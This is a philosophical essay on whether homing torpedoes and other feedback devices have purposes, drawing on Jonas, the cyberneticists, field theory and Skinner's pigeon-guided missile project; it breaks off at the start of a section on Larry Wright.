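Someone who believes, with Leibniz, that a person has a soul without parts could deny that the man is a counterexample. On this view, the surgeon found no purpose because it belongs to a simple substance that no surgeon can find. But that reply also weakens the evidence from searching the torpedo. If a thorough inspection of a brain can miss the thing that has the purpose, an inspection of amplifiers and relays might miss it too. There may be good reasons to think that men have souls and torpedoes don't, but inspecting their parts would not provide them.

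The philosopher Margaret Wilson raised a different difficulty about brains, which *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* discusses as a reading of the mill. If one region of the brain handles sight and another handles smell, we still have to explain how seeing green and smelling cabbage can be one experience. According to the article, this was probably not Leibniz's own concern, since he allowed perceptions that nobody is conscious of. But purpose raises a similar difficulty. The man feels thirsty, sees the glass and moves his arm, and different regions of his brain may handle each of these. He reaches for the glass because the thirst, the sight and the arm all belong to one person, and even a complete list of regions does not explain what makes them belong to one person.

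## Purpose as a property of organisation

Someone who examines a torpedo's parts one at a time will miss anything that lies in the connections between them. Jonas knew this, and he understood the cyberneticists to place the purpose in the receptor, the effector and the coupling together, and in the form of organisation that joins them, rather than in a single part such as a relay.

### Who held this view

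"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) does not treat purpose as a property of organisation, since it sets internal organisation aside. Rosenblueth and Wiener came closer to that view in their 1950 reply to Taylor, because they required a purposeful object to be coupled to its surroundings, that is, connected to them so that it registers signals from them. But they also insisted that purpose must be recognisable from the act, without any study of the object's structure, which would be an odd requirement if purpose lay in that structure.

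Jonas's description fits two of their allies better. In 1946 the New York Academy of Sciences held a conference on "teleological mechanisms", and it published the papers in 1948. The social scientist Lawrence Frank, who wrote the foreword, treated feedback, servomechanisms, circular systems and circular processes as names for much the same idea. He thought science was turning from static entities to processes and the order of events within them. A circular process consists entirely of organisation, because it exists only if each stage acts on the next and the last acts on the first.

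The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired the Macy conferences, where cybernetics took shape between 1946 and 1953. He explained purposive action by circuits with negative feedback, which he called error-operated circuits. He argued that a purposive act stops when it reaches its goal, and that only circuits with negative feedback behave this way. He was mainly interested in such circuits in the nervous system, but the idea is not limited to nerves.

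So Jonas was fair to the movement, if not to its founding paper. He also chose the version that is hardest to refute, because it can hold even if no purpose is found in any single part.

### Crossing two leads

The best argument for this version comes from a faulty repair, in which a technician swaps the leads from the left and right hydrophones of a working Mark 24 torpedo. The torpedo still contains exactly the same components, and each would pass inspection.

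Suppose the target lies *e* degrees to the left. Near the bow, the left signal exceeds the right by an amount roughly proportional to the error, so

*L* − *R* = *ce*.

The steering turns the torpedo *g* degrees to the left for each unit of difference, so the torpedo turns *gce* degrees and the remaining error is (1 − *gc*)*e*. Each correction therefore removes a fraction *k* = *gc* of the error.

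After the swap, the circuit subtracts the left signal from the right and gets −*ce*. The torpedo now turns *gce* degrees to the right, and the error becomes (1 + *gc*)*e*. The swap has changed only the sign of *k*. If *k* was 0.5, each turn now increases the error by half.

The error can't grow beyond 180°. Once the noise comes from behind the beam, the difference between the two sides shrinks. In a rough model, the turn is proportional to the sine of the error and is still 10° when the error is 20°. The torpedo then passes through errors of about 30°, 45°, 65°, 92°, 121°, 146°, 162° and 171° on its way to 180°, where its tail points at the noise. Near the end, each step removes about half of the remaining angle. The torpedo settles on this heading as firmly as it used to settle on the opposite one, so the swap has given it a different goal.

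A second fault shows that the new goal does not lie in the crossed leads. The technician could also reverse the linkage between the steering motor and the rudder, leaving the potentiometer on the motor's side, so that the rudder goes right whenever it used to go left.

| Hydrophone leads | Rudder linkage | *k* | Next three errors, from 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Normal | 0.5 | 10°, 5°, 2.5° |
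| Crossed | Normal | −0.5 | 30°, 45°, 67.5° |
| Straight | Reversed | −0.5 | 30°, 45°, 67.5° |
| Crossed | Reversed | 0.5 | 10°, 5°, 2.5° |

A torpedo with both faults still homes, because the two cancel. Crossed leads can turn a torpedo away from the noise or toward it, depending on a linkage several feet away. Since *k* is a product, its sign depends on every connection around the loop, so neither the leads nor the linkage can have the goal by itself.

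An engineer can also replace the valves in the amplifiers with transistors, or the relay with another kind of switch, and the torpedo will still home if the connections do the same job. If he replaces the hydrophones with light cells, the device will steer toward a lamp. The parts still matter, because a hydrophone that can't detect propellers can't steer the torpedo toward them. But even with a detailed list of the parts, no one could work out which way the torpedo turns.

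### What the crossed leads leave open

The crossed leads show that the direction of a torpedo's behaviour depends on its organisation, but not that the torpedo is a subject, a unified being that could have a purpose.

Many properties depend on organisation in the same way. A pin-tumbler lock with five pins of different lengths opens to one key. If a locksmith puts the same pins back in a different order, the lock needs a different key. The arrangement as a whole determines which key fits, but nobody attributes a goal to the lock on that basis.

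The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg illustrated this gap in *Vehicles* (1984). He imagined small carts with two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp runs faster and the cart turns away. If the wires cross, the cart turns toward the lamp and runs into it. Braitenberg called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive. The names are humorous because readers can see from the wiring diagrams that neither cart has a part that could be afraid or angry.

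In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs through 180°, so that each eye was upside down and back to front. When a lure appeared on one side, the frog struck toward the other, and it did not learn to correct this. The direction of its strike depended on its organisation, just as the torpedo's course does. But it would be strange to say that the operation had given the frog the purpose of missing its food. If frogs seek anything, this one was still seeking food and failing to get it.

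A cyberneticist can reasonably answer that the frog's strike is one loop inside a larger one, in which an unfed frog stays ready to strike and a meal reduces that readiness. The misdirected strike is a failure relative to this larger loop, so the frog's purpose may still lie in its organisation, though in more of it than the part that aims the tongue.

The answer is plausible, but it weakens the case for the torpedo having a purpose. The Mark 24 had no larger loop in which turning away from the noise would register as a failure. The crew would have called a crossed torpedo defective, but the voltages inside its hull would have balanced as usual. A defender of the organisational view would have to say either that one steering loop is enough for a purpose, in which case the crossed torpedo has the purpose of pointing its tail at the submarine, or that a purpose takes more organisation than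 any homing device of the period had. The extra organisation might be the kind by which an animal keeps itself alive, or a kind that a more elaborate torpedo could have.

### Where the organisation ends

The argument about *k* also makes it hard to say what "the organisation of the torpedo" includes. On the bench, a sound on the left moves the rudder, but the rudder's movement does not change what the hydrophones receive. There is no feedback until the torpedo is moving through the water.

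The direction in which water flows past the rudder also affects the sign of *k*. If the propeller runs backward, the water meets the rudder from behind, so turning the rudder to the left swings the nose to the right, as on a ship going astern. This makes *k* negative even though the wiring between hydrophones and rudder is unchanged, with straight leads and a normal linkage. If the hull could hold steady in reverse, the tail would turn toward the noise and the torpedo would back into its target.

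The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby treated this kind of case as normal. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) he defined an organism's environment as the variables that affect the organism and those that its behaviour affects. He then treated the two as a single system, and argued that the line between them becomes partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary. His example was a mechanic with an artificial arm repairing an engine. One can count the arm as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is struggling with.

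Ashby also argued that stability belongs to a combination and not to its members. Two systems that are each stable alone may or may not be stable when joined. In the torpedo, for example, a steering circuit receiving fixed signals moves the rudder to some angle and stops, and a hull with a fixed rudder settles into a steady run or a steady turn. When the circuit and the moving hull are joined, the heading toward the noise is stable if the leads are straight but not if they are crossed.

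By Ashby's definition, the system includes the ship only through its bearing from the torpedo and the loudness of its sound on each side. When the torpedo turns, the bearing changes, which changes the loudness on each side and in turn affects the rudder. The ship's cargo, flag and crew size are outside the loop because nothing the torpedo does affects them until impact.

Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who took part in the Macy conferences, drew a bolder conclusion. *Organism and Artifact*, a commentary on the 1943 paper, quotes his verdict that the paper was "a solution to the problem of purpose". In a 1971 essay he described a man felling a tree with an axe. Each stroke is corrected according to the shape of the cut left by the previous one. Bateson argued that the whole circuit of tree, eyes, brain, muscles, axe and stroke does the correcting. In his view, no part of the circuit controls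 the rest, and its mental characteristics are immanent in the whole, present throughout it rather than located in the man's head.

On this view, the homing belongs to a circuit of ship, sound, hydrophones, amplifiers, rudder and hull. The ship is therefore part of the system that sinks it, which is no more absurd than what Bateson says about the tree. A more serious problem arises when the target also steers. Suppose the crew of a submarine hear the torpedo and keep turning away as it follows. Two processes of correction now run through the same water, one tending to reduce the distance between the vessels and the other to increase it. If goals belong only to the total circuit, this circuit has two contrary goals or none, and we cannot say that the torpedo is chasing and the submarine fleeing.

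Someone who wants to say that has to divide the circuit, and the crossed leads suggest how. Swapping two leads inside the torpedo ends the pursuit, though the submarine's crew may keep trying to escape. The captain can order an end to the evasion without affecting how the torpedo steers. The two goals can therefore be distinguished by the connections they depend on, even though both loops run through the same water. The dividing line need not follow the hull exactly, since a torpedo steered through a wire from the launching vessel would have some of the relevant connections miles behind it.

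Bateson could accept much of this, because he thought the right unit depends on what one is trying to explain. He observed that a blind man's stick is part of the system that explains how he walks, but is no longer relevant when he sits down to lunch. Similarly, one needs the whole loop to explain how a torpedo corrects itself at all, but only the parts inside the hull to explain why it turns toward the noise when another torpedo in the same water turns away.

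### Guidance from the surroundings

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock argue that a homing torpedo's guidance comes from outside its hull. McShea proposed the underlying idea, which he calls field theory, in 2012 and has since developed it with Babcock. The torpedo is one of their standard examples. In *Recent Research*, McShea writes that the torpedo is the directed entity and that the sound field spreading from the ship directs it.

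In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) treat persistence and plasticity as hallmarks of goal-directed things, not as a definition. They borrow the two properties from Sommerhoff and Nagel and ask how anything comes to have them. They answer that goal-directed things sit inside something larger, which for the torpedo is the ship's sound field. A current may drag the torpedo off its path, but as long as it stays within range, sound reaches it at its new position from a new direction, and it can turn back. It can also head for the ship from any starting point in the field. A collision, by contrast, acts on a billiard ball once, at one place, and nothing redirects the ball if it strays.

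Babcock and McShea distinguish the torpedo's mechanism from its guidance. In their argument, the amplifiers and relay matter because they cause the turn, but only the sound guides the torpedo, because only the sound carries information about where the ship is. The same holds for a sunflower that follows the sun or a moth that circles a bulb. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes three levels, with the field above, the directed entity in the middle and its mechanisms below. One of its cases is the dung beetle, which uses the Milky Way to roll its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way.

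Field theory, like the 1943 paper, does not need causes in the future. It also applies to torpedoes that make their own sound, such as the Mark 32, even though a silent submarine has no sound field until the torpedo's pulses reach it. A directed thing can evidently help to make the field that directs it. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) describe how the cells of an embryo secrete the chemicals that then direct where those cells go and what they become.

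Almost anything can be a field in this sense. The wall of a balloon is a field for the gas inside, and the sloping bank of a lake is a field for the rain that runs down it. In Babcock and McShea's example from the Alaskan Arctic, a swarm of mosquitoes is a field for the caribou, which move toward wherever the swarm is thinner. Even a person's intention to buy bread may be a field that surrounds passing thoughts and steers them back to the bakery, though McShea calls this application speculative. Babcock and McShea admit that their concept is permissive, but reply that the concept of a mechanism is no less permissive.

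They also consider the ball in the bowl, which Nagel worked hard to exclude, goal-directed to a very small degree, because gravity is a field and the ball rolls to the bottom from any side. In their view, the beetle is goal-directed to a much greater degree because it contains many levels of fields and directed parts.

But field theory is now using "guidance" in a different sense. In its argument that the torpedo's electronics don't guide it, guidance means information about where the target is. Gravity pulls the ball but gives it no information, or none that anything in the ball could use. In Jonas's example, the ship's magnetism drags one torpedo and a magnetic needle steers another. Both torpedoes are in the same field, and both reach the ship. If the field guides both equally, field theory can't distinguish a signal from a force without describing what is inside the torpedo.

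### Three torpedoes in one sound field

The obvious test is to run three torpedoes, alike on the outside, side by side within range of one noisy ship. The first homes on the ship's sound, the second has the same homing system with its leads crossed, and the third is an ordinary torpedo that steers by gyroscope.

| Torpedo | Ship to the left | Ship to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Homing, straight leads | Turns left | Turns right |
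| Homing, crossed leads | Turns right | Turns left |
| Gyroscope | Keeps its course | Keeps its course |

In the first two rows, moving the ship changes the turn because it changes the field. Within each column, the field is the same, so the torpedoes' three different behaviours come from their organisation.

Babcock and McShea anticipate cases like the third torpedo. In the 2023 paper, they write that fields are necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient, and that the Milky Way does not direct most of the things inside it. In a later chapter, *Agency as Internal Control*, they add that knowing the field never settles whether a given thing will respond to it. Field theory makes no prediction about this, and one has to know the thing's internal mechanisms to find out.

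This reply is reasonable, but it weakens Babcock and McShea's position considerably. If the sound is necessary but not sufficient, as the torpedo's wiring is, the two have the same standing. Babcock and McShea can still say that the sound and the wiring contribute different things, but they can't say that the torpedo's direction comes from outside without adding that it comes equally from inside.

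The second torpedo is a harder case for Babcock and McShea because it does respond to the field. The nearest case they discuss is an imaginary organism that moves toward light when young and away from it later, after a gene has switched. They see two goal-directed systems here. Light directs the organism's movement at both stages, and something else, probably a chemical field in the developing body, directs the switching of the gene. They warn against concluding that the gene guides the organism.

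That may be the right account of the organism. A torpedo's leads, however, usually stay where the last technician left them, and no field pushes them back, so there is just one goal-directed system here, and its wiring determines whether it approaches the ship or flees from it. If "guidance" means information about where the ship is, the sound supplies all of it both to the torpedo that approaches and to the one that flees. But a goal is a state to be reached in relation to a place, and being near the ship and being far from it are different states that the same sound can serve equally well.

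The gyroscope torpedo is a further problem for McShea and Babcock's theory. It keeps its depth by water pressure, a clear example of a field, but it keeps its heading by a spinning wheel inside its hull. McShea and Babcock hold that "internal" and "external" make sense only relative to a stated level, and that a guiding field is always external to whatever it guides, even if both are inside one organism. They could therefore call the wheel external to the rudder. But their theory also requires the field to be a large structure that envelops what it guides, and the wheel is much smaller than the torpedo and surrounds nothing.

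They are right that the wheel can't correct errors of position. If a current carries the gyroscope torpedo fifty yards sideways, it runs on parallel to its old track and never makes up the distance. They compare an old mechanical watch, which stays slow once it has lost time, with a modern one that gets the correct time from a nearby phone. The gyroscope torpedo is like the old watch when it is pushed off its track, but it corrects errors of heading without any outside signal.

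### A missile with a map

A stronger test is a missile that carries a description of its target's position. Before launch, the crew enters the coordinates of the launching point and the target. In flight, gyroscopes and accelerometers measure how the missile turns and speeds up. A computer adds up these measurements to work out the missile's position, compares it with the target's stored position, and steers to reduce the difference. If a gust pushes the missile off course, the instruments register the push and the computer corrects for it. The missile isn't a homing device, because it receives no signal from its target. But it is persistent, can start from many places, and seems to guide itself from within.

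In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea imagine two beetles built on similar lines, one with a map of its surroundings hard-wired into its brain and the other with a fixed programme of footfalls. Both are possible, they say, but "devastatingly fragile". Any mismatch between the map and the ground could send the first beetle the wrong way, and one stumble could throw the second off course. They make the same point about self-driving cars that would need every turn of the wheel programmed in advance for every possible trip. Their claim that guidance comes from outside is therefore about what works, and a single internally guided beetle would not refute it.

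Engineers' experience partly supports this view. An inertial system cannot detect its own errors, so they accumulate. A heading error of a tenth of a degree puts a missile about 1.7 kilometres off course after a flight of 1,000 kilometres. Many cruise missiles therefore check their position along the way, by using satellite signals or by comparing the height of the ground below with a stored profile. Both checks rely on fields in the relevant sense. A missile with only a map is also useless against a ship that has moved from its mapped position.

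Against a fixed target, though, inertial guidance is reliable enough that long-range ballistic missiles have depended on it for decades. The missile keeps measuring its own motion, so it can detect when it is pushed off course. The fragility that Babcock and McShea describe applies mainly to the beetle with the programme of footfalls, which can't register a stumble.

Babcock and McShea could also give the reply they use for a baby's apparently innate fear of spiders. The fear seems to come from inside the child, but they trace it to the chemical fields that shaped the child's brain, and beyond them to the environment in which the species evolved. In the same way, the missile's map came from surveyors or satellites that had observed the target. This is true, but it is a different claim from saying that a field surrounds the missile in flight and redirects it when it strays. Nearly all information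 about distant places came from outside its carrier at some earlier time.

The map also appears in the example Babcock and McShea use most, a sea turtle that uses the earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it hatched. They describe the field as the turtle's only source of information about the way there. But turtles apparently learn the magnetic character of their home beach as hatchlings, so two turtles from different beaches, released at the same spot, would head for different places even though they were in the same field. Each turtle uses the field to work out where it is, but which beach it heads for depends on something it has kept since it hatched.

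A device's guidance can therefore come from inside and outside it in different proportions. The inertial missile stores the target's position and uses almost nothing from outside once it is in the air. The turtle combines a stored goal with a present field. The Mark 24 stored nothing about its target, and the sound continuously supplied the target's bearing. Field theory describes the Mark 24 better than it describes the missile, but the sound supplied only the bearing, and the connections inside the hull made the torpedo turn toward it.

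In the chapter on agency, Babcock and McShea distinguish being goal-directed from being self-directed. Agency, for them, depends on how much of the control runs between levels within the thing itself. A swimmer carried out to sea by a current is goal-directed, in their terms, but has little agency in moving away from the shore. One who swims out to escape the noise of children on the beach has much more. They don't restrict agency to living things, and they grant a little of it to hurricanes.

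One result is that an external field reduces agency. They argue that a bacterium moving toward food has less agency than one tumbling about where there is no food to follow, and that a beetle with covered eyes has more than one that can see the sky. They accept this result, and note that an organism completely independent of its surroundings would be likely to starve. By the same reasoning, a Mark 24 torpedo has more control over itself while circling without a target than after it has detected a submarine. If the torpedo's own purpose lay in its self-direction, it would therefore be found mainly in the part of the run when the torpedo has no target.

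## Whether the whole device is a subject

Someone who grants that no part of a torpedo has a purpose can still think that the whole torpedo has one. Jonas denied that either the parts or the whole has one. He held that only subjects, which can want things, decide and act, have purposes, and that a torpedo is not a subject. His argument begins with a torpedo that has a man inside it.

### The soldier in the torpedo

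A soldier sits in the torpedo, watches the enemy ship and works the rudder by hand. The Japanese navy used manned torpedoes of roughly this kind from 1944. Jonas's reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The purpose of hitting the ship is the soldier's and not the torpedo's, just as the purpose of felling a tree is the lumberjack's and not the axe's.
2. If the soldier climbs out, he takes the purpose with him.
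3. An engineer now puts a mechanism in the soldier's place, and this mechanism has no purpose.
4. Nothing explains why purpose should now spread over the whole torpedo, which had none even when a man with a purpose was steering it.
5. So the homing torpedo has no purpose.

It would be odd if the torpedo gained a purpose by losing the only part that had one. According to Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, Jonas holds the third premise because the mechanism, like the rest of the torpedo, can only run down, whereas an organism keeps itself going. This is why Jonas connects purpose with need.

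The second premise is easy to accept. Once the soldier has gone, the rudder stays where he left it, and the torpedo misses if the ship turns, though he may still want it to hit. Bateson would have disputed the first premise, since he treated lumberjack, axe and tree as a single correcting circuit. But the correcting stops when the lumberjack goes home, and if he still wants the tree down, that wish belongs to him.

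An axe has no feedback, because nothing in it brings the next stroke back to the cut. It is therefore a good comparison for the manned torpedo, which also needs a man to steer it, but a poor one for the homing torpedo, which turns toward the ship with nobody aboard. The cyberneticists thought this difference was the important one. Anyone who argues directly from the axe to the homing torpedo assumes that the difference doesn't matter, which is what they were supposed to prove.

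Jonas can keep the axe for the manned torpedo and rely on the fourth premise for the rest. But that premise is weaker than it looks, because replacing the controller can give the new whole a property that no part of it has alone, including the replacement. For example, a gardener might cool a greenhouse by bending a strip of steel with his fingers until it touches a contact and starts a fan. The bending is his doing, and it stops when he leaves. If he is replaced by a strip of brass riveted flat against the steel, the pair bends when it warms up, because brass lengthens more than steel, although either strip alone would only get longer. Many old thermostats work this way. Someone who reasoned like Jonas would have said that nothing could explain why two strips that don't bend when warmed separately should bend when joined.

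Jonas could reply that anyone who knows how the two metals expand can work out that the pair will bend, but nobody has worked out a purpose from hydrophones and a rudder. That is fair, but it turns the fourth premise into a request for an explanation, and the cyberneticists had a response. Rosenblueth and Wiener saw no important difference between a car with a driver and a car with a mechanism when both followed the same man. On their view, purpose does not have to spread, because the soldier and torpedo together already turned whenever the ship turned, and the engineer's mechanism preserves this.

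The cyberneticist has explained why the whole device steers for the ship, but not why hitting the ship should be one of the torpedo's own ends, which is what Jonas means by a purpose. The thought experiment leaves the burden of proof on whoever says the torpedo has such an end, but it doesn't show that no one can meet it.

### The commander's tool

Jonas next considers the soldier and the torpedo together. To the commander who sends them out, the soldier is also a tool. The commander wants the ship sunk so that his convoy can pass, and he chooses a manned torpedo as he might choose a mine. The soldier and torpedo now form one unit with one use. This unit serves the commander's purpose but does not itself have that purpose.

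Something serves a purpose, in this sense, if it is useful for somebody's end, and it has a purpose if it has an end of its own. A soldier serves his commander's purpose by steering, and he can also have a purpose of his own, which may be the same as the commander's or may only be to look brave or escape a firing squad. The commander doesn't need to know which it is. A mechanism that steered as well would serve him equally, so the man and the mechanism look interchangeable to him. Jonas objects that the cyberneticists took the mechanism to have a purpose just as the man does because it serves one equally well.

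Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, describes how Wiener designed his anti-aircraft predictor to forecast an enemy pilot's moves, then came to see it as a model of the Allied gunner too, and later of human feedback systems in general. A gunner cares what the pilot wants only so far as it affects where the pilot will fly. A theory with this origin would plausibly neglect what it is like to have a purpose, although its origin is little evidence of whether it is true.

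The distinction between serving and having also gives "intrinsic" a second sense. In the 1943 paper, a goal is intrinsic to a device if reaching it is part of how the device performs. In Jonas's sense, an end is intrinsic to a thing if it is that thing's own end. The answers can differ:

| | Does the ship guide its performance? | Is hitting the ship its own end, for Jonas? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun | No | No |
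| Homing torpedo | Yes | No |
| Soldier who wants the ship sunk | Yes | Yes |
| Soldier who steers only to escape punishment | Yes | Only as a means |

The frightened soldier steers exactly as the willing one does, so nobody could tell from the torpedo's track which of them was steering. They would behave differently only if circumstances changed, for instance if the frightened soldier learned that his commander was dead and no one was left to punish him.

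A thing seems able to serve a purpose only if something has one. Nahas argues that a thing has a function only by contributing to some agent's goal, and that philosophers who explain the purposes of organisms on the model of artefacts therefore have the order backward. In a chain of command, for example, the torpedo serves the soldier, the soldier serves the captain and the captain serves the admiral, but if nobody had an end of his own, there would be nothing for any of them to serve. If Nahas is right, purposes in Jonas's sense must exist somewhere. This doesn't rule out the torpedo having one, because a willing soldier is also low in the chain and has ends of his own.

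The example of the commander therefore shows that being useful for an end does not imply having that end. This is valuable because people easily assume that a torpedo has the end it is useful for. To show that the torpedo has no end at all, Jonas needs a further reason, and his is that nothing matters to a torpedo because it needs nothing.

### What the soldier knows from within

Like the search through the parts, the replacement argument counts against the soldier's having a purpose. He grew from a single cell by taking in matter that had no purpose, and a chemist could not have explained at any stage why the whole of him should now have one. If the fourth premise rules out a purpose in the torpedo, it seems to rule one out in the soldier too, and then his climbing out did not remove a purpose from the device.

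Jonas answers that we know our own purposes from within. Sachs connects this answer with another of Jonas's essays, *Is God a Mathematician?*, which imagines an observer who knows all of physics and nothing else. This observer could account for the motion of every particle in the soldier's body. But he would see only streams of matter that meet in one place for a time and then separate, and he would have to regard the soldier's individuality as a fiction. Jonas argues that we know it isn't a fiction because we are living bodies ourselves and have "inside knowledge" of what that is. He adds that "life can only be known by life". On this view, a person's experience of himself allows him to recognise a lion, a starfish or a maple tree as alive too.

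This answer is convincing about the soldier. Few people would stop believing that they have purposes because a chemist couldn't derive those purposes. However, it requires Jonas to give up his fourth premise. If the soldier has a purpose that no account of the matter in his body explains, then the lack of such an explanation for a torpedo isn't a sign that it has no purpose.

Jonas is left with a difference in evidence. Each person knows his own purposes from the inside, and nobody has such knowledge of a torpedo. But nobody would have it even if torpedoes had purposes, just as nobody has it of a starfish. To infer from his own case that a starfish has purposes, Jonas must rely on a resemblance, and he must choose which resemblance counts. He chooses being alive, while the cyberneticist chooses feedback. By outward behaviour alone, a homing torpedo is more like a hunting animal than a maple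 tree is. Jonas may still have chosen correctly, but a person's knowledge of his own purposes doesn't show which resemblance counts.

Sachs accepts the criticism of cybernetics but doubts that a science of organisms should depend on inside knowledge. He thinks biologists can describe what distinguishes an organism from a guided missile without it, by studying how the organism's processes maintain one another. If he is right, Jonas's all-knowing physicist lacked some biological knowledge that would have let him tell the soldier from the mechanism.

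### The theorist who leaves himself out

Jonas also appealed to what we know of purpose from the inside. He accused the cyberneticist of describing behaviour, purpose and thought from the outside and applying the description to everyone but himself. When the cyberneticist writes a paper, he thinks of himself as choosing words to convince people, rather than as a device correcting its heading, and he expects readers to judge his reasons.

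The 1943 paper is open to this charge because it appealed to awareness for people but only to behaviour for machines.

A cyberneticist can drop the exemption, though. Rosenblueth and Wiener's *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) was a reply to Taylor, and writing it was presumably a purposeful act. They could say that they compared each draft with his objections and changed whatever failed to meet them, until they found nothing left to change. They could call this negative feedback and also a real purpose, since on their theory this kind of purpose consists in such correction. The charge of self-contradiction would be decisive against someone who wrote a book to prove that nobody acts for a purpose, but Rosenblueth and Wiener held that purposes are real and common.

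They still face one difficulty. The same draft might both silence Taylor and be correct, in which case a record of their corrections wouldn't show which they were aiming at. Either man would probably have said he knew which it was, and he wouldn't have consulted the record to find out.

The behaviourists, who explained what people and animals do by their history and surroundings, faced a related objection. In *About Behaviorism*, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1974), the best known of them, lists 20 common claims about behaviourism that he considers wrong. One is that behaviourism must apply to the behaviourist himself, so he says only what his conditioning makes him say, and it cannot be true. The last step doesn't follow. A sailor says "forty feet" because he was trained to read a depth gauge, and he is right if the depth is forty feet. Skinner doesn't seem to have exempted himself,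 either. He calls his book a personal view and remarks that, as a behaviourist, he has to say "necessarily" so.

Skinner was also sceptical about how much people learn by looking inward. Someone who leaves his dinner says he doesn't feel hungry, and the timing of the feeling makes it look like the cause. Skinner thinks that going without food produces both the feeling of hunger and the eating, and that what people observe within themselves is a by-product of their history. If so, the soldier may be wrong about why his hand moves the rudder. But Jonas needs only that the soldier is after the ship and knows it. Skinner questions what the feeling explains, though he doesn't deny that people can observe themselves.

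### Pigeons that steered for grain

During the Second World War, Skinner worked on a weapon much like Jonas's manned torpedo, with pigeons in place of the soldier. Armed forces had used animals in similar ways before. *Pigeons in a Pelican*, Skinner's 1960 account of the project, repeats a story about the English Channel in the First World War. British submarines released food as they passed, so gulls learned to follow submarines, including German ones, and watchers on shore looked for the flocks. The gulls wanted only food, but they served the purpose of finding submarines.

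In the summer of 1942, when Bell was testing the Mark 24, a man whom Skinner remembers only as Victor came to the University of Minnesota looking for an animal psychologist. He wanted to put dogs in antisubmarine torpedoes to hear submarines and steer toward them. Every company he approached turned him down, but one of them, General Mills, took an interest in the pigeons Skinner was already training and gave Skinner the top floor of a flour mill to work in.

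Skinner's first apparatus, in 1940, was a hoist on wheels. The pigeon wore a jacket that left only its head and neck free, and its head movements controlled motors that carried it up, down or sideways. As the hoist rolled toward a bull's-eye on the far wall, the pigeon steered itself to the centre, where there was grain. In this device, the pigeon's goal and the goal of the whole apparatus were in the same place.

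The later design, which Skinner's team built for the Pelican, separated them. The Pelican was a gliding missile whose control equipment took up so much space that it had no room for explosives. A lens in the nose would project an image of the target onto a translucent plate, and a pigeon facing the plate would peck at the image. Four air valves rested against the edges of the plate, and each peck briefly jarred them open. When the pigeon pecked the centre, all four let in the same amount of air. When the image was as little as a quarter of an inch off centre, the valves on one side let in more, and the difference in pressure sent a correction to the missile's controls.

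The pigeons learned to do this for a few grains dropped occasionally onto the plate. The team made the grain so infrequent that a bird would track a target for minutes without any. It also taught the birds to ignore patches representing clouds or anti-aircraft fire, and to stay with one target when another was in view. One pigeon kept an imaginary missile aimed at a street corner on an aerial map for five minutes.

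No pigeon ever steered a real missile. In a simulator built to move like the Pelican, three birds together followed a target around a room. But in January 1944 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government agency that paid for the work, refused to extend the contract, and it upheld that decision after a final hearing. At the hearing, a live pigeon pecked steadily at a projected image. When a scientist blocked the beam, the bird stopped instantly, and when the image came back, it started again within a fraction of a second. Skinner thought this demonstration lost him the case. The committee could discuss the lag in a signal without thinking about what produced it, but it couldn't take the proposal seriously once the box was open and the bird was visible.

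Nobody would say that the pigeon pecked because it wanted to hit a ship, and a successful flight in combat would have killed it. The obvious explanation is that it wanted food, and the team did have to work out how hungry to keep the birds. Skinner himself would have preferred to explain the pecking by the bird's history of rewards. The pecking may also have become a habit with no goal, since birds left over from the project struck the right target after six years of inactivity.

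This is awkward for the idea that a weapon's purpose is located in whatever part controls it. The pigeon controlled the Pelican, but its purpose, if a pigeon can have one, was to get grain, which was not the weapon's purpose. The soldier takes the purpose of hitting the ship with him when he climbs out of the torpedo, while the pigeon takes only its interest in grain when it leaves the missile. In Jonas's example, the controller's purpose and the weapon's goal look the same because the soldier happens to want what the weapon is for. The soldier who steers to escape punishment is partly like the pigeon, because his reason for steering differs from the weapon's goal.

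The pigeon's purpose didn't determine which way the missile would turn. Crossed air tubes, like the Mark 24's crossed leads, would have turned the missile away from the ship while the pigeon, still hoping for grain, pecked at the ship's image until the image slid off the plate.

Nor was there just one pigeon. The nose of the Pelican had room for three, each with its own lens and plate, and the missile was to follow the majority. Suppose that each bird is on target 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. At least two of the three are then on target with a probability of

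0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

or about 97 percent of the time. The trio is more reliable than any bird in it, which is another property of a whole that its parts lack.

If the missile was falling toward two ships, the birds might choose different ones. Skinner's team devised a system that punished the bird in the minority, which then switched to the ship the others had chosen. The missile's target was whichever ship two of the birds were pecking. No bird pecked to reach agreement, except perhaps one that had learned to avoid the punishment.

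The Pelican missile and the pigeons steering it had a goal, but it was not their own as a single subject. When a hawk dives at a mouse, the same animal is hungry, sees the mouse, steers toward it and eats it. In the Pelican, the pigeons were hungry and the missile was meant to reach the ship, but reaching the ship would not have fed them. A crack in the missile's wing would have mattered to the pigeons only if it moved the image on the plate.

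So the Pelican supports Jonas's distinction between serving and having a purpose better than his own soldier does. Skinner calls the animal in such a weapon an "unwitting hero", and unwitting service is what Jonas had in mind. But the same case weakens the replacement argument. An engineer who replaced the pigeons with an electronic tracker would remove the only parts of the missile that wanted anything, and the missile would steer for the ship as before. The pigeons' desires had never made the ship its target. If anyone had the purpose of hitting the ship, it was the people who trained the birds and those who would have launched the missile.

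## Makers, history and observers as the source of its purpose

The Pelican missile had a tracking system because Skinner's team wanted the missile to hit ships. In the 1970s the American philosopher Larry Wright based a general theory of teleology on explanations of this kind. On his theory, what a thing is for depends on why it is there, so examining how it works now can't establish its purpose.

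### There because of what it does

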